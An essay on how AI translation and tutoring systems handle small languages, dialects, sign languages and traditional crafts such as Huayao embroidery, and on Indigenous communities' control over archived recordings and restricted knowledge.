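Which version of a small language a translation system reproduces depends first on the texts it learns from. These are mainly sentences paired with their translations, and for a small language the pairs come from the few institutions that had a reason to translate, such as churches, governments and Wikipedia. A system that learned mostly from scripture may write a text message in scriptural language. Outsiders' writing about a people also influences how the system describes them. Global Voices' *Indigenous digital activists in Mexico assert their self-determination* (2025) describes a forum where Verónica Aguilar said that AI draws on what already exists, much of it folklorising material from the last century.

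Developers then label each text, usually with its language but not its dialect, so the system learns many forms under one name and tends to produce the most common one. Software assigns many of these labels and makes more mistakes with small languages. It may label a page in an unusual dialect as a neighbouring language, and the developer then never trains on it. Similarly, if the people who transcribe recordings for speech recognition write everything in the standard spelling, the system learns to do the same, and speakers of other dialects see their words corrected on the screen.

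The usual scores for machine translation compare the output with a reference translation by a person. BLEU counts matching words and runs of up to four words, while chrF compares runs of up to six letters and normally ignores spaces. Etuh and Jiya give three Igala forms of "I am going to farm", but not the region each comes from. Suppose the reference is *Na lo to ko* and capital letters are ignored. The three forms would then score as follows.

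| Translation | Words that match the reference | chrF (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| *Na lo to ko* | 4 of 4 | 100 |
| *La lo to ko* | 3 of 4 | 80 |
| *Unalo toko* | 0 of 2 | 96 |

Native speakers supplied all three versions, but only one gets a perfect score, and the two measures rank the other two differently. Developers tend to keep the model that scores highest, so whoever wrote the reference translations influences which dialect the finished system writes.

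That person usually wrote in the standard form. *INDIC DIALECT* (2026) notes that existing test sets for Indian languages consist almost entirely of language standardised to official or school norms. Changing the formula may not help either. *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias* (2026) tested 19 models on nine dialects and describes a "catastrophic failure" of the traditional measures on translations from standard Bengali into dialect.

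A newer training method needs no reference translations. The system translates an English sentence into the small language and back again, and is rewarded if the resulting English is close to the original. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used this method to improve NLLB, a translation model from Meta, in languages such as Central Aymara, Friulian and Wolof. The translations also became closer to human ones, which is a gain for languages with few translators. But the reward depends only on the English, so a system that put everything into one dialect would not be penalized.

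### Training on one dialect or on several

About 40% of the sentences in Etuh and Jiya's dataset come from speakers of Idah, the most prestigious dialect. Etuh and Jiya trained one model on the Idah sentences alone and another on all the dialects. The Idah model had a BLEU score of 13.2 on Idah, 11.5 on Ankpa, 9.1 on Ogugu and 8.5 on Ibaji. The mixed model scored 11.66 overall. Etuh and Jiya conclude that mixing dialects makes a translator fairer.

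They are probably right, but their figures don't prove it. They give only an overall score for the mixed model, so it could be just as uneven across dialects as the Idah model. Weighted by the number of sentences from each dialect, the Idah model's four scores average about 11.7, the same as the mixed model's score, with half the training text. The Idah score is also doubtful. Of the 459 Idah sentences, 444 went into training, which leaves at most 15 for the test unless it reused training sentences. All of these scores are low on a scale that runs to 100.

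If the mixed model really scored 11.66 on every dialect, Ibaji speakers would gain about three points from it and Idah speakers would lose about one and a half. A developer who looked only at the average score for "Igala" would see no difference between the two models and could overlook the problem. Etuh and Jiya also cite an existing collection of 3,253 sentence pairs without dialect labels, on which another developer's system scored about 18.7. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but someone who wants a better translator quickly has a good reason to use more text and ignore the labels.

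### When machine translations become training text

Developers may also be using machine-made text without knowing it. In September 2025, Jacob Judah reported in MIT Technology Review on Kenneth Wehr, a German who had taken over the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Wehr found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written almost all of its articles, often with machine translators. He deleted most of them and later asked for the edition to be closed, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated to Judah that 40 to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations.

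Errors in machine-translated Wikipedia articles can end up in later translation systems. A well-meaning volunteer pastes a translation into a small-language edition that has too few fluent editors to correct it. Developers then download the edition as training data because it is free, is labeled by language, and may be the largest collection of text they can find in that language. The new system learns the errors, and volunteers use it to write more articles. Learners who find these articles can't easily tell that the sentences are wrong.

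Wikipedia also offers its own translation tools. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24*, its tool MinT covers more than 70 languages that the other services don't, including 27 that have no Wikipedia yet. A fluent editor can save hours by correcting a draft from such a tool, but without that editor, a new Wikipedia could begin with articles that no speaker has read. Editors of larger editions can act against bad translations. Holwerda (2026), in *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes a report by 404 Media that editors restricted a number of people paid to translate articles with AI, after finding that the translations added errors.

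The problem goes well beyond Wikipedia. For *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues gathered 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages that seemed to be translations of one another, and grouped those with the same meaning. Of these translated sentences, not of the whole web, 57.1% belonged to groups covering at least three languages. Only 9.4% of all English sentences had any translation.

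Thompson and colleagues used translation quality to infer which translations were machine-made. Sentences that existed in only two languages scored 74.5 on an automatic measure of translation quality, and those in eight or more scored 68.3. People are unlikely to have paid for poor translations into so many languages, so machines probably produced them. Sentences in the ten languages with the most text appeared in an average of 4.0 languages, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least. The researchers conclude that machines produced most of the translated text in the smaller languages, and a large part of all web text in those languages.

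The researchers could not calculate the share of translated text for the 36 smallest languages in the sample. Languages that no translation service supports should not have the problem. The web pages date from 2017 to 2020, before the first popular chatbots. Translation systems have improved since then but have also become much easier to use.

The subject matter also changes as sentences appear in more languages. Linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic, and conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of those in two languages but 40.1% of those in eight or more. Many in this category came from low-quality articles, probably written for advertising revenue, on subjects such as deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. A model trained on translations of these articles could learn to write about such subjects in a language without learning anything about its speakers' customs.

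Filtering can make this worse. LASER, the software that had matched the sentences, scored machine translations as closer to the original than human ones in all seven language directions tested, so a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring pairs may discard some of the human translations. Thompson and colleagues suggest spotting machine translations by the number of languages a sentence appears in.

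Translated text can still be useful if developers know it is translated. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes a model deliberately trained on such text in ten languages, including Welsh and Swahili, in the hope that the main patterns of a language survive imperfect translation. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) cites evidence that text translated from English helps models for Indian languages. It also cites a test in which models trained on text translated into English were worse at handling acceptable English than models trained on text originally written in English. Developers working with a language that has almost no other text online may have to accept this kind of drawback for a while.

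### Signs that nobody uses

Sign languages have no widely used written form, so developers of sign-language systems can't start from Wikipedia and need recordings of people signing. In October 2026, Deaf people in New Zealand warned that AI was misrepresenting New Zealand Sign Language (NZSL), which about 25,000 people use. For *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language*, Dalton-Reedy (2026) interviewed Catherine Greenwood, who chairs the official NZSL Board, and Rāhera Turner, who chairs a Māori Deaf advisory group.

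Greenwood wants learners to ask whether Deaf people helped to build a system and whether its signs are correct. A wrong sign could do serious harm in a hospital or a court. Turner has seen AI-generated signing and says it looks unnatural and lacks the *wairua*, or spirit, of people's own signing. She also objects to people making up signs. The article doesn't say how often the systems get signs wrong.

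CCS Disability Action's *Te reo Māori Turi* describes a group of Deaf Māori who created signs for Māori concepts, taking care to stay true to both Deaf and Māori culture. Their signs were new, as an AI company's would be, so the objection is not to new signs as such. The difference is that members of the community made the Deaf Māori signs and can drop any that don't work. A learner who practises with an animated signer at home may not find out that nobody else uses a sign until they use it with a Deaf person.

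Deaf New Zealanders have also had others make decisions about their language. Schools used to discourage children from signing. Deaf education accepted NZSL only in 1993, and it became an official language in 2006. Many Deaf people now earn a living teaching it, and Greenwood asks what will happen to their income if avatars take over. Learners would also lose Deaf teachers who can correct them and introduce them to other signers.

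Neither Greenwood nor the Board rejects the technology. *Sign language AI avatars to include Māori concepts, signs* (1News, 2025) reported that Deaf Māori welcomed Kara Technologies' plans for avatars. These would draw on a library of more than 10,000 signs, including Māori ones, and are meant for times when interpreters are late or unavailable. ACE Aotearoa, an adult education body, considers avatars useful for low-risk tasks such as transport announcements, but not as replacements for interpreters. The Board adds that people who appear in public videos have not agreed to let AI developers train on them by doing so. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, has made similar demands about recordings of spoken Māori.

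### Does a language need AI to survive?

Marco Martínez, an Ayuujk activist from Mexico, thinks AI would not revive a small language even if it learned the language and all its dialects perfectly. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) summarises his argument that a language survives because people plan for its use and older people pass it on to younger ones, and that believing AI automatically revives a language draws attention away from both. Martínez also sees little point in including a language in a system whose code its speakers don't own.

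The Ayuujk linguist Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil contrasts a language with a dance, which takes place at a particular time. People use a language all day, to argue, think and even dream, so confining it to an archive or a culture ministry's budget misses most of it. She points out that states encourage storytelling apps in Indigenous languages but not systems for health care, courts or public offices. She calls this "glottowashing", making a show of welcoming many languages without doing so.

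In an October 2026 column for El País, Aguilar Gil wrote that nobody would dispute including Indigenous languages in technology if digital tools were collective goods with fair access for all. She worries that companies will use the languages to make money, and she thinks communities should decide whether they need AI at all, given the water, energy and minerals it uses. Global Voices' *Four villages in Tibet have a lot to tell us about AI* (2024) describes how the city of Rongwo has expanded onto land that belonged to speakers of Manegacha, a small language in Tibet, and argues that a chatbot that spoke Manegacha would not give them any say over it.

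Other speakers see more danger in being left out. In September 2026 the Mixtec engineer Moisés Hilario López addressed Mexico's Chamber of Deputies in his own language. *They Want to Erase Us From the Digital Cloud* (Saldaña and Méndez, 2026) reports that he asked why AI could learn French and German but not Mixtec, and blamed a lack of political will. He said that Mixtec children hide their language to avoid mockery. If their phones answer only in Spanish, they have one more reason to give it up and, later, one less reason to pass it on to their own children. Chidambaram (2024), who runs a software company, predicts that people will naturally move to a dominant language if they can't use AI in their own.

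This is plausible, but Chidambaram offers an opinion without data, and children were giving up small languages long before chatbots existed. Besides asking the state to fund living archives and train AI on elders' voices, Hilario López wanted it to make platforms act against hatred of Indigenous-language speakers, and to pay artisans and teachers to pass on their trades in their own languages.

The two sides agree that people should be able to use these languages for serious things. FILAC's *Cuaderno de estudio N. 3 Mexico* (2026) says that even widely spoken languages such as Nahuatl and Mixtec are at risk because institutions offer no real places to use them. India is trying to provide some. El Punto Crítico's *Analizan capacidad de la IA para rescatar lenguas en India* (2026) describes a state-backed contest for multilingual AI in farming, health care, benefits and legal advice. A clinic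 with a good AI translator could let a patient describe a pain in Mixtec, but it might also decide that it no longer needs a nurse who speaks the language.

Researchers have mostly measured how well AI systems translate small languages, not whether more people speak the languages as a result. *The Serendipity of Claude AI* (2025) tested Claude on the 13 national languages of Mali and found fairly robust results for Bambara, which has little text online, but not for the languages with the least. That could help Bambara speakers today, but a translation score doesn't show whether anyone becomes more likely to speak Bambara to a child. Mexico may soon provide a case to study. AI companies there are training a model on Indigenous languages and expect first results in about a year, according to Update Me's *Desarrollan inteligencia artificial para comprender lenguas indígenas de México* (2026).

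### Would one standard form be so bad?

An AI translator that always writes one dialect spreads a standard, and a standard can help a small language. Basque is a well-studied example. Its speakers in Spain and France had several dialects and several ways of writing them. In 1968 the Basque language academy, Euskaltzaindia, began establishing a common written form called *batua* ("unified"), following proposals by the linguist Koldo Mitxelena. Batua drew mostly on the central dialects.

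In standard Basque, "I have seen the house" is *Etxea ikusi dut*. A speaker of the western dialect, Biscayan, would say *dot* instead of *dut*. If the reference translation is in the standard, the Biscayan sentence matches two of its three words, and an automatic corrector would probably underline the third. People quarrelled most bitterly over the standard's use of the letter *h*, which speakers in Spain had long stopped pronouncing but now had to write.

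The standard made it much easier to produce schoolbooks, news and official forms for all Basque speakers. In the Basque Autonomous Community, the share of people aged 16 and over who speak Basque rose from about 24% in 1991 to 36% in 2021, according to the regional government's surveys. Laws, money and Basque-language schools did much of this, but running those schools with a different spelling in each valley would have been hard. The standard also led some Biscayan speakers to feel that their own Basque was wrong. And people who learn a language don't always use it. When researchers listened to street conversations across the whole Basque Country in 2021, only about one in eight of the people they heard was using Basque, which fits Aguilar Gil's argument about daily life.

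Breton shows that a standard spelling is not enough to sustain a language. Brittany is *Breiz* in some dialects and *Breih* in the dialect around Vannes. A 1941 spelling combined them as *Breizh*, so that both groups could read the same word in their own way. But most families stopped passing Breton on in the decades after the Second World War, and surveys put the number of speakers at about 200,000 in 2018 and little more than 100,000 in 2024. Many younger speakers learned Breton at school, and older native speakers sometimes find them hard to understand.

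A standard therefore seems to do the most good when it adds a common written form and leaves people free to speak as they did. Basque speakers could argue with their academy, and a Biscayan family could write *dut* on a form and go on saying *dot* at dinner. AI systems make this separation harder to keep, because people also talk to them at home. A developer could preserve it by building a system that understands both words and lets users choose which one it writes. The developer would need text and recordings labelled by dialect, like those Etuh and Jiya have begun to collect for Igala.

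## What does a learner take from an AI tutor in a craft or art?

A language app can show a Basque learner both *dut* and *dot*, and the learner sees the whole difference. A craft is harder to show on a screen, because masters know many things they can't put into words, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge.

### What an apprentice learns besides the instructions

A girl learning to embroider beside her aunt gets instructions that would fit on a page, but she also learns by touch how hard she can pull the thread before the cloth puckers. She learns timing, such as how long to work on one figure before filling the space around it. When she makes a mistake, her aunt may stop her mid-stitch, while her hand is still in the wrong position. After some years, she can judge for herself that a corner looks empty. She also gains standing among the women who stitch together, until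 someone trusts her to make a wedding skirt. That standing gives her permission to vary the work, so a change that her aunt would have unpicked in the first year may now pass as a good idea.

*From Craft Practice to Aesthetic Cognition Transmission* (Yuan, 2026) reviews research consistent with this. Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger argued that apprentices learn by taking part in a group's real work, taking on more responsibility over time. Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman pointed out that an apprentice can watch what a master does but not how the master decides. They proposed "cognitive apprenticeship", in which teachers make their thinking visible and coach learners through the task.

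An AI tutor could do some of this, but it can only work from what somebody has recorded. In the table, "motion capture" means recording a person's hand and body movements with cameras or sensors.

| What the apprentice learns | Text | Images and film | Motion capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | A rough description | How the cloth looks when the tension is right | Position and speed of the hand, but pressure only with extra sensors |
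| Timing | The order of steps | The pace of the work | The exact rhythm |
| Correction | Common mistakes and remedies | Comments on a photo of finished stitches | Differences from a recorded movement |
| Judgement | Reasons the master can state | Many examples of good work | What the master did, but not why |
| Standing in the group | Rules about who may do what | Who works with whom | Almost nothing |
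| Permission to vary | Rules the master can state | Accepted versions, if someone collected them | Differences between recorded masters |

Better sensors won't help much with standing and permission, because those depend on other people's decisions. Motion capture can also narrow a craft. If the software compares the girl's hand with a recording of one master, it will treat another master's grip as an error.

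*GatheringSense*, a study of 48 people, found a similar split for literati gatherings, a traditional social occasion of Chinese scholars. AI-generated media made the cultural symbols easier to read and attracted people at first, but they learned much more about the ritual's rules and each person's role by taking part in person.

### Eighteen embroiderers and an image model

The Huayao are a small group of Yao people in the mountains of Hunan, China. Huayao women cover their skirts with dense cross-stitched animals and plants, often with small figures inside larger ones. They work without sketches, and one skirt takes a year or two. Few old skirts survive, partly because people traditionally buried many at funerals.

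*Cultural Erosion or Innovation?* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an image model could produce such patterns. General models tended to confuse Huayao patterns with those of other cultures, such as Japan's, so the researchers fine-tuned one on 152 Huayao images. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers without changing the rest of the model. The original and fine-tuned models then drew a tiger, a dragon, a snake, a rat and a fish from the same prompts.

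Ten artisans judged the ten images on six qualities. The researchers turned the artisans' spoken comments into scores, with 5 for "very similar to our Huayao style" and 1 for no resemblance, and checked each score with the artisan.

| Quality | General model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Even balance of black and white | 0.74 | 4.56 |
| Figures inside figures | 0.0 | 4.42 |
| Recognisable figures | 4.36 | 3.86 |
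| Accurate symbols | nearly 0 | 2.20 |

Averages below 1 shouldn't be possible on that scale, so some images must have received zeros, which makes the size of the gaps uncertain. But fine-tuning clearly taught the model the style much better than the symbols.

A standard software measure missed this weakness. It scores how far apart two sets of images are, and lower is closer. Compared with one half of the real collection, the fine-tuned images scored 119.9 and the other half of the real collection scored 119.4, so the model's patterns looked about as typical as real ones. (The measure is unreliable for sets this small, and the model had trained on the same patterns.)

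One artisan explained that the eight-pointed flower represents the Yao people, the stone pattern represents Huayao cross-stitch, and a wedding skirt must have the *dazi* flower. A pattern in the right style could therefore still be wrong for a bride. Yuan and colleagues attribute some of the model's weakness with meaning to LoRA's limited capacity. A larger model might do better, but a picture of a skirt doesn't show what occasion it was for, so someone would also have to record that.

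### What the artisans thought

The other eight artisans discussed 25 of the fine-tuned model's images. Two of the artisans were among the community's five state-recognised "inheritors", and six were relatives and neighbours who often embroider together.

The artisans were relaxed about changes to the main figures. One inheritor said there was no such thing as a Huayao-style tiger, since her ancestors probably stitched tigers they saw in the mountains and she stitches the ones she sees on television. Another woman liked a dragon but found its body too fat and its edges too empty, and said she would fix both while stitching. But the artisans mostly thought nobody should change or replace the small traditional motifs that fill the spaces. A learner copying finished images could easily miss that only some parts of the skirt are open to change.

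The community's preferences also change. In the 1970s a simplified style based on Han Chinese line drawings became popular, and by the 1990s women had returned to the older forms. One artisan said that a new pattern can last if many people start stitching it, but hardly matters if only one person does.

They disagreed about what AI would do for them. One was glad to save thinking time. Another, with more than 40 years of experience, couldn't wait for machines to weave the patterns, because hand-stitching is slow. A machine-woven skirt costs about 800 yuan and a handmade one about 20,000, so machine weaving could hurt people who sell handmade skirts. The inheritor who stitches tigers from television praised the images for recalling the styles of different decades, but she also asked, "what is there left for us to create?"

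Yuan and colleagues link these attitudes to skill, reporting that novices tended to be neutral while some of the most skilled artisans felt threatened. Their examples don't fit this pattern well, because they illustrate the novices' view with a quote from a woman with over 20 years of experience, and the inheritor expresses both praise and worry. The artisans had seen the images only briefly, and the researchers suspect that novelty hid some negative opinions.

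### When a wrong dog is useful

In the follow-up, *Toward a culturally situated perspective* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), artisans created patterns with AI instead of only judging them. Ten women and girls, from their teens to their seventies, first described their ideas aloud while researchers typed prompts into systems such as ChatGPT-4o. The artisans couldn't convey what they wanted in words alone, and they had little control over the layout.

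Two months later, eight of them tried three other ways of working with a fine-tuned model:

- describing a pattern in words
- starting from a photograph, often of a local plant or animal
- building the design in the order they normally use, from main figures to secondary figures to fillers

Photographs gave results closer to the artisans' own surroundings, and the step-by-step method was closer to how they compose. Six artisans also wanted the AI to continue a half-finished design when they were stuck, but its additions didn't fit.

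The AI's mistakes prompted the artisans to say what did not fit Huayao culture, which most of the women had struggled to define when researchers asked them directly. When a prompt for a dog produced a Chihuahua, an artisan called Juanhua said it was a foreign dog, not a Huayao one. Dianhua, who is in her seventies, objected to a rabbit that sat still, because a rabbit should be jumping or eating grass. Their teachers had shown them how to compose a pattern but had rarely told them what would make one wrong.

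Yuan and colleagues conclude that artisans and AI redefine the task as they work. A developer might set the task as "draw a dog in Huayao style" and measure how well the model does it. By rejecting the results, the artisans worked out that they wanted a local dog doing something a dog would do. The researchers call this view "culturally situated task definition" and want practitioners to keep the final say over what is worth making. The artisans exercised that control at home, where nearly all of them added signature motifs such as the Stone Flower when they embroidered the AI's patterns.

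These corrections came from people who already knew the craft. A beginner alone with the same model might stitch the Chihuahua and never learn that it was odd. The sample included two learners with less than three years of experience, but the study didn't test what they learned. The researchers' questions may also have drawn out rules that a chatbot session would not.

Other Huayao people care about where a pattern comes from. In *The in-situ AI pattern merchant* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), researchers played an "AI Cross-stitch Pattern Merchant" at a local festival. Young women enjoyed using AI to express themselves, while older embroiderers judged the results by the community's standards of beauty and proper conduct. This led to tension over legitimacy, labour and authority. A learner can get a pattern from AI in seconds, but she still needs the older women to accept her as an embroiderer.

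### Lacquerware and its "cultural essence"

Makers of Chinese lacquerware coat objects in many layers of tree sap and decorate them. In *LacAIDes*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a tool for designing lacquer patterns that double as electronic circuits, which can, for example, make a plate respond to pressure. The tool uses four AI agents, which suggest ideas, write a prompt, draw the pattern and check the circuit. The researchers fine-tuned the image model on 946 traditional patterns that three experienced artisans had vetted.

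Of the 34 people who joined a month-long workshop, 14 finished (3 artisans and 11 students). They rated the tool's usability at 78 out of 100 and its support for creativity at 81. These scores exclude the 20 people who left, all of them students. They may have left for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as lacquer allergies or the length of the workshop. The workshop had no comparison group.

The study also shows little about how well AI teaches lacquering, because a craftsman taught that part in person. The AI helped with the patterns and circuits, but nobody tested whether the students could later design a pattern without it.

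The artisans liked previewing patterns because it is hard to keep revising them on the lacquer itself. One worried about being replaced as a designer, and another found that some outputs still differed from the real culture. An artisan also asked what would happen if the tool produced images that "violate the cultural essence" of the craft. People who carry on a tradition can accept several versions of it as authentic, so this fear makes most sense if it is about patterns that no lacquer artisan would accept.

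Vetting the training images can't rule that out, because the model recombines them. The tool's categories are also narrow. In the example instructions that Li and colleagues published, the first agent must classify every idea as floral, dragon, wave, cloud, phoenix or geometric, and may not add another label. A goldfish, which the tool suggests elsewhere as a symbol of harmony, has no category of its own.

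### A digital twin of which master?

Annie Yuan, a computer scientist who did not co-write the Huayao studies, proposes recording how masters think as well as the patterns they use. An "AI Expert Twin" would be a computer model of an expert's way of working. To build one, researchers would watch a master at work and conduct interviews, in part by asking the master to look back on particular moments and explain them. They would then map the master's actions and identify the judgements behind them. In jade carving, for example, the action might be to remove material from the upper edge, and the judgement behind it might be that the stone's colours make another part worth keeping for balance.

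The twin would use these judgements to set exercises, explain decisions and give feedback. A learner might choose between two ways of carving a stone and defend the choice. Separate AI tutors would guide particular projects and follow the learner's progress over the years. Yuan places all of this before the learner enters a real workshop, where they would still learn to handle tools and materials and work with a mentor over a long period.

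Yuan doesn't say who would choose the masters. Developers would probably start with officially recognised masters, because they are easiest to find. For Huayao cross-stitch, that would mean five women, and it might leave out a neighbour who has stitched for 60 years without a title. South Korea's pansori title holders gained influence over their art in a similar way.

Masters also differ. Yuan notes that two people with similar technical skill can produce different work because they see different possibilities, but the proposal has no procedure for handling such differences. Suppose one carver would save a green streak in the jade for a leaf, while another would cut it away to remove a crack. Each choice belongs to a plan for the whole stone. A twin that merged the two carvers could combine their choices into a plan that neither would follow, as a chatbot might when it blends several versions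 of the Bagre. Making a separate, named twin for each master would avoid this and let learners see the disagreement, but it would cost more.

The recorded reasons may also be wrong. A carver who acted on a feeling may come up with a sensible explanation when an interviewer asks for one. Yuan also wants to use learners' responses to help refine the system, which could shift it towards what beginners often do unless masters check the changes.

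So far the idea is mostly untested. Yuan's paper doesn't report a working system or any trial with learners. A companion paper, *AI Expert Twin* (2026), describes a first attempt to capture expert knowledge in a heritage workshop and presents it as a sign that the idea is feasible. An AI tutor needs a master's knowledge, but capturing that knowledge doesn't show that anyone can learn from the result.

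Some masters doubt that an AI tutor could work. For *Hands and Algorithms*, Bianco and Ferrara (2026) interviewed ten craft and design experts in northern Italy, some of whom had little practical experience with AI. A master artisan whose workshop's motto is "Thought by Hand" told them that "excellence cannot be achieved with means accessible to all". A designer who works with wood said that only a person can make certain judgements about a material. Curators and researchers were more willing to imagine AI as a store of cultural memory.

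### Learners who have no master

Many learners would be happy with competence, even if the Italian artisan is right about excellence. The 18 women in the first Huayao study were 56 years old on average. A granddaughter who grew up in a distant city may have no one nearby to teach her, and her alternative to an AI tutor could be a few books and videos. A tutor could help her tell a Stone Flower from other motifs, suggest what to practise next and answer questions at any hour. She would then know what to ask if she later found a teacher.

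Huayao women learn this craft by imitating existing patterns many times before they create their own. An AI system could supply more patterns to imitate, but a learner might never move on from copying, or might copy the system's mistakes because its patterns look convincing.

Bearers can benefit more safely because they can reject the AI's mistakes. The embroiderer who planned to slim down the dragon was using AI for her own new work. Younger Huayao artisans already plan designs with paper, chalk or drawing software, so a generated sketch changes their practice less than it might seem. AI can also help with the business side. The designer who works with wood told Bianco and Ferrara that promotion was harder than cutting or designing.

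### A trial that lasts two generations

None of these studies followed beginners long enough to find out whether they learned a craft. Trials of AI tutors in 2026 mostly measured school results, such as maths scores, which work well for subjects with agreed answers. A trial for embroidery would need other measures. It would also need separate comparisons for learners who have a master and learners who don't, because their alternatives to an AI tutor are different.

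Where there are masters, researchers could randomly assign beginners to learn from a master alone or from a master and an AI tutor. Where there are none, they could give two groups the same patterns and films, and give one group an AI tutor as well. Everyone would practise for the same number of hours over about two years. Tradition bearers from several families would help design the tests after agreeing on terms for consent and pay.

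At the end, each learner would make a piece without AI, on a cloth they hadn't used before. Bearers who hadn't taught any of the learners would judge the pieces without knowing who made them.

To test judgement, researchers could show each learner 20 pieces. Ten would contain mistakes, such as a wedding skirt without its *dazi* flower, and ten would be unusual versions that bearers accept. A learner who rejected everything unfamiliar would catch all ten mistakes but also reject all ten acceptable pieces, so researchers should report both counts.

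They should also measure variety across each group. Suppose four versions of a motif make up 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the bearers' own work. The chance that two randomly chosen pieces share a version is the sum of the squared shares, or 30%. If the AI group's shares were 70, 20, 10 and 0%, the chance would be 54%. An average skill score would not show the loss of the fourth version, even if every learner embroidered beautifully.

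In the next and most important test, each learner would teach a new beginner without AI, and the bearers would judge that beginner's work. Five years later, the researchers would return to see who was still stitching and whether neighbours trusted them with wedding skirts.

If 60% of one group and 40% of the other were still practising after five years, the trial would need about 97 learners per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if pupils of the same master turned out alike. That is probably too many for Huayao cross-stitch, so the full trial would suit a craft with hundreds of beginners. A small workshop could start with the 20-piece test, which takes only an afternoon.

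## Who may decide what an AI system records and teaches?

An AI tutor for embroidery needs recordings of embroiderers, and whoever owns the recordings can decide who learns from them. Archives had this problem long before AI. They hold many of the older recordings a developer might want, and relatives of the people recorded often have little say over those recordings.

In March 1890 the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes took a wax-cylinder phonograph to Calais, Maine, to test it in the field. Over three days he filled 36 cylinders with Passamaquoddy songs, stories and vocabulary, mostly from two men, Peter Selmore and Newell Josephs. *Scraped Without Asking*, by the blogger rawveg, describes them as the oldest surviving ethnographic field recordings in the world. Harvard's Peabody Museum kept them until 1970, when they went to the Library of Congress. For most of that time, Passamaquoddy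 people couldn't realistically listen to them, and only 26 of the cylinders still play.

### How a collector comes to own a voice

Copyright protects a work once someone has fixed it in a lasting form, such as a book or a tape. An old song that has passed from singer to singer usually has no identifiable author, so nobody holds the copyright. A recording or a dictionary counts as a new work, and the rights usually go to whoever made it or persuaded the speakers to sign their rights away.

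The Lakota Language Consortium, a non-profit founded by two non-Native people, Jan Ullrich and Wilhelm Meya, acquired rights over much of the teaching material for Lakota, a living language. It began working with the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe in North and South Dakota in the early 2000s. From 2005, Ullrich worked on a dictionary with Delores Taken Alive, a fluent speaker born in 1933, and other elders. According to Newser's *Language Preservationist Banished by Sioux Elders*, which summarises an NBC News investigation, the consortium paid elders for their time and got exclusive publishing rights in return.

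*Speaking Authorship*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, explains that the consortium registered the copyrights solely in its own name, so members of the tribe need its permission to use the recordings, even those of their own relatives. In August 2020, after Delores Taken Alive died, her grandson Ray asked for the recordings of her voice. He told Schafer (2024, *Standing Rock to sue to gain Lakota language materials*) that Ullrich had refused to share them without a grant. Ray Taken Alive, who teaches high school Lakota, then posted his own lessons on Facebook, based on what his grandmother had taught him, and received a copyright notice. The consortium didn't respond to Schafer's questions, but it has repeatedly said that it does not own the language itself.

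That is correct as law, but it doesn't help much if few fluent speakers are left and one organisation owns the main dictionary and recordings. *Speaking Authorship* proposes that Congress change the law so that courts presume a tribe to be joint author of any language materials that outsiders make with its speakers. Ray Taken Alive could then have got the recordings from the tribe. But under American law each joint author can usually license a work without the co-author's consent, as long as they share the profits. The consortium could still let an AI company train on the recordings, and the tribe would get a share of the money but couldn't prevent the training.

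Other old recordings from Standing Rock have gone back to the people they came from. The North Dakota Council on the Arts' *Project underway revisits century-old recordings made at Standing Rock* describes a project to restore songs that collectors recorded there a century ago. Lakota singers are re-recording some of the songs, elders are helping to interpret them, and tribal members will be able to listen.

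### Stories for winter

Some knowledge is meant only for certain people or certain times. Many Navajo families tell Coyote stories only in winter. In parts of Aboriginal Australia, some songs are for women and others are for initiated men. LoDagaa people heard the Bagre by joining the association, but anyone who bought Goody's book could read it.

UNESCO's Ethical Principles ask outsiders to respect such customs even if this limits what the public can see. Courts have occasionally enforced these customs. In 1976 Pitjantjatjara men in central Australia persuaded a judge to stop the sale of a book by the anthropologist Charles Mountford. The book contained secret religious knowledge that their elders had shared with him decades earlier, and they feared the effect if women, children and uninitiated men saw it. They relied on the law of confidence, which protects secrets shared on the understanding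 that they will not be passed on. Their case was helped by the fact that they knew whom the elders had told and could identify the book that disclosed the secrets.

Training a language model on an archived story would probably lose any restriction on its use and make it impossible to impose one later. An archive usually keeps a restriction such as "winter only" in its catalogue, separately from the recording or transcript, so a program that gathers training text may copy the transcript without it. If the warning is at the top of the page, the developer's software may remove it along with the menus and cookie notices. Even if the warning survives, training doesn't store the story as a document with a label attached, so nobody can later take that one story out of the model and restrict access to it.

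Suppose a child asks a chatbot for a Coyote story in July, and every event in the story matches what a Navajo grandfather would tell in January. The child has still learned an incomplete version, because the tradition includes the rule that these stories are told only in winter and the experience of waiting for the first frost to hear them. The chatbot could add a note about the season, but it would still have told the story at the wrong time. To follow rules about gender or initiation, the chatbot would also have to know who is asking, and a user can claim to be anyone.

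Software can follow such rules if it looks documents up instead of learning from them. Mukurtu, an archive system that grew out of work with the Warumungu community in Australia, lets a community decide who may open each item, for example by family or gender. A chatbot that retrieves passages from such an archive could check the date and the user's account before opening an item. This works only if the developer hasn't also trained the model on the same material.

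### Consent, principles, labels and licences

In July 2026, Indigenous advocates took these problems to a United Nations expert body in Geneva. According to rawveg, they argued that universities, museums and archives have no clear obligation to respect a people's authority over its own knowledge, and can treat doing so as a courtesy. The advocates asked for data sovereignty, a people's authority over how others collect and use data about them and their culture. Several tools to support data sovereignty already exist.

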